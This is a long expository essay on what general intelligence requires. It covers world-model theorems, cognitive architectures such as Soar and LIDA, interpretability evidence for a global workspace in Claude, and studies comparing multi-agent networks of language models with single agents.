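The robot on the rail could not reliably turn the correct way unless it carried one bit of information down the corridor. Nayebi proves a general version of this result. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both will bet the same way and must do badly after at least one. The minimum average shortfall grows with how often such pairs occur and how one-sided the bets are. For the robot on the rail, where the correct turn is certain, the minimum is one half. The robot on wheels avoids the problem because its two histories end in different observations.

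*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works in several environments and must learn from experience which one it is in. Suppose two apartment blocks have identical lobbies, but a robot should press the left button in one and the right button in the other. A robot with a near-optimal policy for both blocks must arrive in the two lobbies with different memory contents.

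The theorem also limits how similar the robot's memory can be in the two blocks. Suppose the robot always reaches the lobby, pressing the wrong button loses it 10 points, and its total score is within 1 point of the best possible in each block. Then someone who inspected its memory and knew what to look for could correctly identify the block at least 90% of the time. If the same button worked in both blocks, the robot wouldn't need to distinguish them.

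A robot could satisfy the first theorem with a single bit of memory. Remembering which block it is in doesn't give the robot a model of the block. To decode the effects of actions from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of additional test goals.

Nayebi also concludes that if an agent does well overall on tests that come in blocks, for example some about lifts and others about locks, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within every block. He calls this property informational modularity. The guarantee is weak for rare blocks. With an average shortfall of 1% and bets at least as one-sided as 80 to 20, the agent can confuse histories that need opposite bets in at most about 5% of cases in a block that makes up half the tests. For a block that makes up 2% of the tests, the calculated limit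 is above 100%, so the result provides no guarantee.

The word "modularity" suggests more than the theorem proves. One undivided memory could preserve all the distinctions about lifts and locks, so the theorem gives no reason to think an agent needs separate modules for them.

Nayebi makes a similar argument about emotion. If a change in conditions reverses the best bet, the agent must track which conditions apply. He compares the variables that do this to functional primitives of emotion because they can affect behaviour across many tasks. A mood could track conditions, but so could a stored record that the fire alarm is on. The theorem therefore supports the need to track conditions but does not show that emotion is necessary, though it may still be a requirement for human-like intelligence.

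Nayebi stresses that an agent need not preserve a distinction that no goal tests. What it must contain therefore depends on which goals someone chooses, much as Chollet's measure depends on a chosen range of tasks.

### Agents that are competent only in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is competent everywhere. They point out that success at a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in, and that an agent can still succeed while being quite wrong about parts of the site it never needs. They argue that a standard covering all goals fails to distinguish serious ignorance from harmless ignorance.

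They support this with a proof that, for certain imperfect agents and any δ below 1, there is some deep enough goal at which the agent falls short by more than δ. The proof is narrower than their claim that general agents are not universal. It applies to deterministic agents that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone, with no memory of their past actions, and a long sequence of sub-goals is the kind of task that calls for such memory. It also doesn't rule out an agent that meets the standard up to a fixed depth, which is all that Richens and colleagues assume.

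Their positive result is more useful. Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time, using goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on that transition's probability and on no other. If a deterministic agent falls short by at most δ on these goals, and δ is below one half, the error in the estimate for that transition is at most

[ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ] / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives a limit of about 0.044 at n = 50 and 0.032 at n = 500, so much deeper goals bring only a small improvement. Reducing δ to 0.01 at n = 50 lowers the limit to about 0.013. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of a transition without being good at very long tasks, provided it is very good at shorter ones. However, the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so an examiner can certify an agent's model only where that probability is already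 known.

A general agent's success with lifts is evidence that it contains accurate information about lifts, but its model of the boiler may be poor or missing if none of the goals it achieves depend on the boiler.

### From information to architecture

The theorem of Richens and colleagues yields a stronger kind of requirement than most of those on Laird and Wray's list, because an agent couldn't avoid it even with unlimited computing power. But the requirement is modest. A lookup table that held a good action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and an experimenter could recover the odds from its entries just as from the robot's arms. Yet such a table does no planning, has no part that stores a model, and needn't have learned anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

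The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations. But it rules out an agent that can handle long sequences of goals while its policy contains no accurate information about how its environment works.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In their view, this removes a major reason for avoiding explicit models, the difficulty of learning accurate ones. If every general agent has to learn a model anyway, developers may as well build one explicitly and gain the benefits for planning and safety. A defender of the bitter lesson would instead let the agent learn the model during training. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't compare how much data or computation each method needs.

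The assumptions about the environment are also unrealistic. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent mistakes such as a robot losing the only key. The probabilities must also stay fixed, whereas real lifts become less reliable as they wear out. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and nobody could list the states of a real apartment block. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on agents to be stronger in more realistic settings, which is plausible but unproved.

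Their theorem also concerns many goals in one environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers many environments. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt finds that agents that adapt when the environment changes need a causal model. Richens and colleagues explain why adapting takes more knowledge. Suppose a lamp lights and the lift doors open at the same moment after the robot presses the button. The robot can predict both events without knowing whether the lamp's circuit opens the doors or the doors switch on the lamp. If someone removes the lamp, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the doors will still open.

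None of these theorems requires an agent to have a body. Their states and actions are abstract, so they can describe a website or a file system as well as a building. An agent whose goals all lie in software needs information about how that software responds. If its goals include carrying parcels upstairs, it needs information about parcels and stairs, and skill in other areas is no substitute. The theorems don't restrict how the agent gets this information. It might have practised on real stairs, or its developers might have trained it on text or on records from other robots. Whether these sources can teach it enough is an empirical question.

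## Integration inside one system

A system can have many abilities and still lack integration if one part can't use what another detects or works out. Suppose a delivery robot has a camera program that reads signs almost perfectly and a planner that finds the quickest route on any map. The camera program reads an "out of order" sign on the lift, but the robot has no way to pass that information to the planner. The planner's stored map still shows the lift as working, so the robot drives to the lift and waits.

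Separate tests would not reveal this fault. If an examiner gave photographs to the camera program and maps to the planner, both would get full marks. A total of scores for separate abilities, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, can therefore be high for a badly integrated system unless some tasks need several abilities at once.

An engineer could fix this robot by adding a single link that deletes the lift from the map whenever the camera program reads those words. The robot would still ignore a flooded corridor, or a tenant who tells it that the lift is stuck. People who consider integration a requirement for general intelligence want a system's abilities to combine in ways that its designers never planned.

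### Designs with a shared store

A cognitive architecture is a design for a complete thinking agent, with memories and processes that stay the same from task to task. In Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, all the parts share one working memory. This memory holds the current situation as linked symbols. For example, it might record that a robot is in the lobby with a parcel that belongs on the fifth floor. Soar's knowledge of how to do things consists of if-then rules, and any rule can respond to anything in working memory.

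A decision cycle starts with input, when perception adds the fact that the main lift is out of order. All the rules whose conditions now hold fire at the same time. One rule proposes taking the main lift and another proposes the goods lift at the back. Other rules add preferences. One marks the main lift as better because it is nearer, and another marks it as unacceptable because it is out of order. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one action, in this case taking the goods lift. Further rules carry it out by changing working memory, where they can also place commands for the wheels. Then the next cycle begins. Soar's designers equate a cycle with about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

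If there are two goods lifts and no rule favours either, Soar reaches an impasse. It automatically sets up the smaller problem of finding out which lift is better and works on it with the same kind of cycle, perhaps by recalling an earlier delivery. A process called chunking turns the result into a new rule, so the same impasse needn't arise again.

Soar plans with the same rules and working memory it uses for everything else, so it has no separate planning module that could be cut off from visual information. A rule about broken lifts works the same way whether the robot learned that the lift is broken from a camera, a tenant or its own memory. But the rules can use that fact only if it is represented as a symbol they recognise. If the lift rattles in a way that suggests it will soon fail, and the system has no symbol for that, the rattle can't affect the decision. Soar's developers have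 eased this problem for spatial information by adding a store of shapes and positions, where an agent can place an imagined object and check whether it would hit anything.

Blackboard systems allow the parts to differ more. In Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, specialist programs posted hypotheses about syllables, words and phrases in a shared data store called the blackboard. A hypothesis about a phrase could prompt another program to search again for a word it had missed. No program needed information about which program had posted a hypothesis or which would use it.

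Bernard Baars's global workspace theory (1988) applies a similar idea to the brain, but limits the space in the shared store. Many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly independently. At any moment, a small selection of their results enters the shared store, and the brain broadcasts that selection to all the processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, argue in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that this system evolved so that specialised processes could combine their abilities and work together on new tasks. Other neuroscientists dispute the theory.

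LIDA, developed by Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis, turns global workspace theory into a software design. About ten times a second, it builds a picture of the current situation from its senses and the memories they call up. Small programs called attention codelets select portions of this picture and form coalitions, which compete for the workspace. One coalition might contain the sign on the lift and another a tenant's greeting. If the sign wins, LIDA broadcasts it to all its memories, so designers don't have to specify in advance which ones will use it. The memory for events can record the sign, while the memory for skills offers suitable actions, which then compete to be selected.

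These designs have not produced general machines. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, had a workspace but only assigned US Navy sailors to new posts. People have built more than a hundred systems in Soar, most for puzzles and toy tasks. A shared store is evidently not sufficient for general intelligence, though it might still be necessary.

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere tried to describe what such architectures had converged on. Their Common Model of Cognition has parts for perception and movement, a long-term memory for facts, another for skills, and a working memory through which the other parts mainly communicate. Because it models human-like minds, it supports claims about intelligence like ours better than claims about all general intelligence. The agreement is also less impressive because the three researchers had close ties. Laird and Rosenbloom created Soar together, and Lebiere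 worked on ACT-R, an architecture from the same university.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a different blueprint in 2022. Its perception module estimates the state of the world, and its actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them, with lower scores for better outcomes. The actor revises the sequence to lower the predicted score, and the agent carries out the first action. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for instance by making the perception module pick out signs when a robot needs to find a lift. The design also includes a short-term memory.

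LeCun specifies the system's parts but leaves most of their contents to training. Perception and the world model must share a description of the world, which the system would learn from data, whereas Soar's designers write many of the symbols themselves. A learned description could include the rattle. LeCun's blueprint is a research proposal that argues for the design without testing it.

### Does a general system need a common channel?

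The argument for these designs is that a general system must handle unforeseen tasks, some of which will need unforeseen combinations of abilities. Abilities can combine only if information passes between them in a form the receiving part can use, so a general system needs a common channel or format.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Ten abilities allow 1,013 combinations of two or more. Many would never be useful, but designers can't know which an unforeseen task will need, and they can't prepare each one separately.

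The second premise is also true, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it, because designers could instead connect every part directly to every other. With ten parts, this takes 90 one-way translators, nine for each part. A common format takes 20, one into the format and one out of it for each part. Adding an eleventh part requires 20 more translators in the direct design and two more with a common format. The same arithmetic applies when the parts are separate models that exchange messages. A common format therefore saves a lot of work, but designers with unlimited resources wouldn't need one.

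Programs can also pass information through the outside world. The camera program could print a note that the planner scans, although both would need to use the same language.

The premises establish that information from any part must be able to reach any other part that turns out to need it. They don't establish that this requires a separate component, such as a blackboard. They also don't support the limited capacity of the workspace in global workspace theory, since a channel with unlimited capacity would allow all the same combinations. Defenders of the theory need other reasons for the limit. One is that a body can do only one thing at a time, so something has to determine which information will guide the next action.

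The argument also depends on the system having separate parts, which supporters of the bitter lesson can question. On their view, a network trained end to end on whole tasks, with no hand-designed division into parts, will learn to pass information wherever the tasks require it.

A transformer's designers provide the channel through which its parts share information. At each token position, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. But the design doesn't determine the format of this information, such as which pattern of numbers represents a broken lift, or whether different parts of the network use the same pattern for it.

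Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, explains why training might produce a shared format anyway. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text has shown which it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", and other players' names should activate it too. A single pattern for "basketball" that all these computations can read and write saves the network from learning a separate one for each. Nanda compares it to the agreed interfaces between parts of a well-organised program. He thinks a shared pattern is less likely for a concept that only one computation produces and only one other uses.

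### What training on many tasks did to Gato and PaLM-E

If a system's abilities draw on the same learned knowledge, training on one task should sometimes improve performance on another, which researchers call positive transfer. In interference, the opposite effect, learning one task makes a network worse at another. Two systems from the early 2020s showed both.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. DeepMind converted images, text, button presses and robot movements into tokens and trained a single network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari video games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari beat humans on 44. Adding the other tasks seems to have made Gato considerably worse at Atari, probably in part because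 the tasks competed for the same weights. DeepMind also left some tasks out of the original training and later trained Gato on a few examples of each. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing.

For PaLM-E, published in 2023, Google connected a large language model to a network that processes images and trained the combination to plan for robots. In one simulated setting with very little robot data, adding data from other robots and general image and language data more than doubled the success rate. But the new training made the model worse at generating language. Its performance fell by about 87% in the smallest version, which has 12 billion weights, and by about 4% in the largest, which has 562 billion.

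PaLM-E's result suggests that interference between abilities combined in one network can depend on the network's size rather than being unavoidable. It also shows that knowledge can pass from one kind of task to another inside a network without a hand-built blackboard. Scores alone can't show how it passes, which could be through a common format or many direct links.

A network trained end to end can also develop specialised regions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, searching 18 language models for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. Disabling these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while disabling randomly chosen units did not. With the same method, they found units specialised for reasoning and social understanding in some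 models but not in others. Training seems to produce this kind of specialisation only sometimes, which is consistent with Nayebi's theorem on informational modularity, since the theorem does not guarantee separate modules.

### Looking for a shared format in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked more directly for a shared format inside the company's Claude models. They began with information that a model could put into words, because in people, being able to report something is the usual sign that it has reached the workspace. They then tested whether the model also uses this information for other purposes.

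Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, h_final is the list at the last layer, and J_ℓ is a grid of numbers, averaged over contexts, that converts a small change in h_ℓ into the resulting change in h_final. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's ordinary output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A high score for "spider" means that h_ℓ would, in an average context, make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Without the averaging, the score would also reflect how the model used the information in one particular prompt.

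Each token in the vocabulary corresponds to a pattern in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as everything that a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can express in combination. J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the experimenters swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the stream unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 problems with a hidden intermediate step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

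The "spider" pattern might have contained some of the pattern for "8". To check, the experimenters also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number.

A common format should let many computations use the same pattern. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the replacement raised this to 101 (53%). It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for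 a common format is good for some kinds of concept and weak for others. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may fail to find the patterns it uses for them.

The robot's camera program had information that its planner couldn't use. Claude sometimes has information like this too, but a question can make it available. When Claude continues a passage broken into lines of equal length, it has to track how many characters each line contains. It breaks its own lines in about the right place, yet the lens shows no numbers, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties has no effect. If someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear in the J-space. For one passage, the model answered 46, and with the replacement it answered 65. It also used the J-space when asked which letter the number starts with, and the replacement changed its answer from F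 to S.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on the problems with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging the tone of a text and finding an answer in a passage. Translations, summaries and sonnets were worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. Text in the context window can evidently do some of the J-space's job. It works rather like a blackboard, since the model can later use anything it has written there.

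They describe tasks the model can still do after the removal as automatic and those it can't as flexible, and admit that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. The distinction could become circular if "automatic" comes to mean only "works without the J-space". The line-length experiment avoids this problem because the model uses the same information in both conditions and only the task differs.

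Two further findings match the theory of a limited stage with a broadcast. First, when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Second, the network's weights amplify and move J-space patterns selectively. In the middle layers, the parts that process each position amplify these patterns about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, which copy information between positions, seems to specialise in moving them. When the experimenters disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in the stream fell from 54% to 9%. Its next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads.

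Anthropic did not design a workspace into Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model that had only been pretrained. This strongly supports the claim that a trained network can develop its own common format.

### Criticisms and limits

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. One of them, Nanda, reproduced its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, so they are not unique to Claude. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but doubts some of the more specific claims about its properties. On some prompts in his replication, replacing the answer worked about as well as replacing the intermediate concept. Those cases leave open a simpler explanation, in which a general pattern for "French things" contributes to both "France" and "Paris" and the model doesn't take two steps.

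Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that some of the information in these models is available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that it forms a single workspace. Information useful for arithmetic and information useful for stories might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The Jacobian lens selects patterns for their effects on later output, so it would tend to find influential patterns even if they had nothing else in common. The specialised attention heads are evidence of a shared mechanism, but the scores are averages, and some heads may carry only part of the J-space.

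They also point out that global workspace theory describes a workspace connecting specialised modules, and the study did not find such modules. Claude may instead consist of many overlapping computations of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't know what causes information to enter the J-space. The brain's workspace is also thought to depend on circulating signals that keep a thought active, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token.

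The lens also has limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It can't show how concepts are related. If it finds "robot", "trolley" and "behind", it doesn't show which object is behind the other, which a planner would need to know. Cognitive architectures such as Soar store such relations explicitly. A transformer may well represent them somewhere, but this study doesn't locate them.

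Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, one that brains and machines both arrive at. But human brains and Claude are only two cases, and they are not independent, because Claude learned from text that humans wrote. The removal experiments show that Claude's network depends on its J-space for certain tasks. Another network could conceivably do the same tasks with many direct links, but it would need more weights and training.

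The J-space also consists of patterns for words, possibly because a language model mostly takes in and produces words. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. The delivery robot would need something like it. Words can easily express "out of order", but the planner needs the shape and width of the gap to get past a trolley in the corridor. These experiments did not test whether a trained network's shared format can carry that kind of information.

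## General ability from networks of separate systems

Soar, Gato and Claude each combine abilities inside one system. A network of separate systems might be general even if none of its members is. General intelligence would then require enough systems with different abilities and a way to link them.

### Three versions of the idea

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a version of this for the human mind in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as made of tiny processes called agents, which are far simpler than agents built around a language model. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on another called Add. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, which switch on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder only switches other agents on and off, but together with all the agents under it, it can make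 a tower. Minsky attributed intelligence to the variety and organisation of these agents, none of which is intelligent by itself.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies a similar idea to technology. His "comprehensive AI services" consist of systems that each perform some task. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even if it had to know a great deal about history or engineering. Research and development connects the services, and Drexler treats it as another set of tasks to automate. When people need something new, existing services help to build a service that provides it. The generality lies in this process. Drexler (2019) writes in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, that "automated service development is general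 intelligence".

The most recent version is the "patchwork" route of Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Its parts are AI agents with different skills and tools, each short of AGI, defined there as the ability to perform any task that humans routinely can. Shared communication protocols let the agents find each other and send work. An agent passes each task to whichever member is best at it or has the right tools, and splits up tasks that no member can do alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the resulting general ability as a property of the network of interactions, not of any individual member. Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could emerge without anyone planning it, and its agents might hire people for a few specialised jobs.

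Minsky's agents are mindless, whereas a member of a patchwork could be a language model that already performs most human tasks. A successful patchwork would therefore be much weaker evidence that general ability can come from narrow parts than a successful system of Minsky's agents would be.

The proposals also differ on learning. A network that only distributes work among fixed specialists would not be general by Chollet's definition, however many specialists it had, because it would never acquire a skill. Drexler's proposal addresses this by having the network build new services. But someone or something has to recognise the new problem and decide what would count as solving it. In Sotala's account, AI researchers do this. If a single service did it for every problem, that service would look very much like a general system. Drexler's proposal needs many limited services to share this work,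 and it is an open question whether they can do so for unforeseen problems.

### How a present network handles a task

Suppose a user asks a network of language models how a merger will affect a company's profits. The lead model, often called the orchestrator, writes a plan and three assignments. One sub-agent will read news and regulatory decisions, another will read the company's official filings, and a third will estimate the merger's effect on the company's operations. Ordinary software starts a model for each assignment, with its own context window and list of tools.

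The filings agent searches for documents, copies out the revenue figures, and writes and runs a short program to calculate the trend. Then it writes a one-page report. The software puts the report in the lead model's context window, but not the hundred pages it is based on.

When all three reports have arrived, the lead model compares them. If one uses last year's revenue and another uses this year's, the lead model sends a question back. Once the figures agree, it combines the reports into an answer.

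In this example, the model integrates abilities that engineers built separately. The search engine and the program that runs code are not connected, but the model can read the output of one and write the input for the other. A language model could do the same for the delivery robot. It could read "out of order" in the camera program's output and ask the planner for a route without the main lift, so engineers wouldn't have to anticipate that combination. The context window serves as the blackboard, with text as the common format.

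This works only as far as the tools' interfaces allow. If the planner accepts only a starting point and a destination, the model cannot pass it information about the lift.

### One agent against several

A network usually makes many more calls to a model than a single agent does, and extra calls can help without any cooperation. For example, a developer can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found that in 53 of the 123 comparisons where a network had beaten a single attempt by one model, it was no better than a vote over repeated attempts. The proportion may not hold for the whole literature, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically designed networks consistently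 lost to such votes while costing up to ten times as much.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large comparison with matched budgets. They tested a single agent and four kinds of network:

- independent, in which members work alone and the system joins their outputs without checking them
- centralised, with a lead model
- decentralised, in which members debate as equals
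- hybrid, with a lead model and some direct messages between members

The study tested 260 combinations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. All the systems had the same tools and prompts, and the agents in a network shared a total of as many steps as a single agent could use.

| Task | One agent | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
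| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The figures are average success rates. Financial analysis gained a great deal because its parts are largely separate, so one agent can study filings while another studies regulation. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised network assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every member could already see, and only the third member did anything useful.

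Messages also use up the token budget. A centralised network took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. At the reported average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, that is about 170 tokens per turn for the network and 670 for the single agent.

Kim and colleagues derived from their results the rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is fairly weak. The statistical effect behind it is no longer significant after correcting for the small number of task sets, and extra agents barely improved results on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded at well below 45% of them.

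Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In their network, a lead model talked to the customer, a database agent read and changed records, and a third agent advised on company policy. They limited the total text the network could generate, based on how much the single agent normally used. Over 12 combinations of model and company, the network's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the network at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

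But the lead model in this network never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this network than against using several agents for customer service.

### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let C be everything in its context, M the messages that a network would write from C, and Y the correct answer. Then

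I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In principle, a single agent with all of C could write the summary itself and then do whatever the next agent would have done.

One study compared a single agent with five kinds of network on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder. The single agent and the networks had the same limit on thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly and the best network 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The networks did clearly better at 100 tokens, where neither they nor the single agent could do much useful reasoning.

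The inequality assumes that the agent has all the information and, given C, uses it perfectly. Real models use their context less well when it contains irrelevant text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in one model's context with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% a network that worked in steps was clearly better. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the material won't fit into one context window, one of the limits Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork to overcome.

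Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as a formula. If an agent finishes with context M and passes on a shorter message m, the network's gain at that point is

H(M | m) − β × Δ(m)

H(M | m) is how much information the message leaves out. Δ(m) is how much of the information needed by the next agent is lost, and β is the weight of that loss, which is assumed to be greater for more capable models. Shortening a message therefore helps if it mostly removes information the next agent doesn't need. Because nobody measures β independently, the formula predicts the direction of results better than their size.

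Their experiments mostly fit it. In a text-based household game, one agent found an object and told another where it was, a short message that contained nearly everything the other agent needed. The network scored 19 points higher than a single agent following the same plan with the full history in view when both used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 2 points higher when both used the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Planning trips with constraints that applied to the whole trip required agents to pass each other much more detail. On that task, the network scored 2 points higher than the single agent with the small model and 23 points lower with the larger one.

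In the household game, the comparison overstates the network's advantage, because making a single agent follow the plan reduced its performance. With the larger model, a single agent that could work in its own way completed 90.3% of the tasks, compared with 89.5% for the network. The small model still did better as a network, improving from 36.6% to 54.5%.

The case for a network should be strongest when its members hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which had to choose one of four candidates. All five copies saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six further pieces, which favoured the right one. The copies could have found the answer by pooling their evidence. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.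 A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

The agents shared all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. They even did better, at 24.8%, when the experimenter replaced their messages with ones about other cases. Stronger models may share information more successfully, but a communication link doesn't guarantee that agents will use it well.

Practical networks fail in related ways. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these fall into three groups: design faults, such as unclear roles; poor coordination between agents, such as acting on different versions of the situation; and inadequate checks on results. Cemri and colleagues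 concluded that better models alone won't fix all of these failures. A list of failures can't establish whether a single agent would have done better, but it does identify extra work that comes from using a network.

### Is a firm a fair example?

Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of agents to firms because a firm can do things that no single employee can. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can design, certify and build an airliner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that agent networks also often fail in the same ways as human teams, and may do so more frequently.

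A firm can do things that none of its employees can do alone, but it is a poor example of generality arising from narrow parts because each employee already has general intelligence. If an aircraft manufacturer replaced every employee with a program that performed only that person's current duties, it might keep producing aircraft until a regulator banned one of the materials. Responding to the ban would require recognising a problem outside everyone's job description and learning how to solve it, which none of the programs could do. The firm's ability to cope with the unexpected therefore depends heavily on the general intelligence of its staff.

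The brain is a better example in one respect, because it is clearly general even though no single neuron can learn chess. Minsky was right that a general system can be made of parts that aren't general, whether or not he was right about the particular agents he proposed. But neurons grow and learn together from the start, so the brain isn't evidence that engineers can build narrow systems separately and then make them general by connecting them.

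### The lead model

Critics of the network idea can argue that any generality in a current network lies in its lead model. In the merger example, the lead model divides the work into sub-tasks, assigns them and checks whether the results make sense. If it can do this for tasks that nobody foresaw, it already has much of what people mean by general intelligence, and the rest of the network is more like a set of assistants and tools.

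*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) supports part of this objection. It reports that when all the agents in a network are copies of one model, one copy playing each role in turn can match or slightly exceed the network's performance at much lower cost. In those cases, the separate agents add little to what the model can do alone.

Other evidence suggests that a network's performance doesn't depend only on its lead model. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised networks for web research. In all three model families, networks with strong sub-agents did better than networks with a strong lead model. But the sub-agents were also general-purpose language models, so the result doesn't show that general ability can come from narrow members.

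Tomašev and colleagues propose that a network is a patchwork AGI when it routinely solves a wide enough range of tasks that no member can solve alone. Whether a network meets this criterion depends on how its designers distribute the tools. In their example, four agents produce a financial report: one searches for documents, another extracts figures, a third runs code, and the lead agent assigns the work and writes the summary. If the lead agent had all of those tools, it might produce the report by itself. Designers could also create a "collective" ability by moving a tool from one agent to another. A better test would compare the network with its best member after giving that member every tool. Kim and colleagues similarly gave all their systems the same tools.

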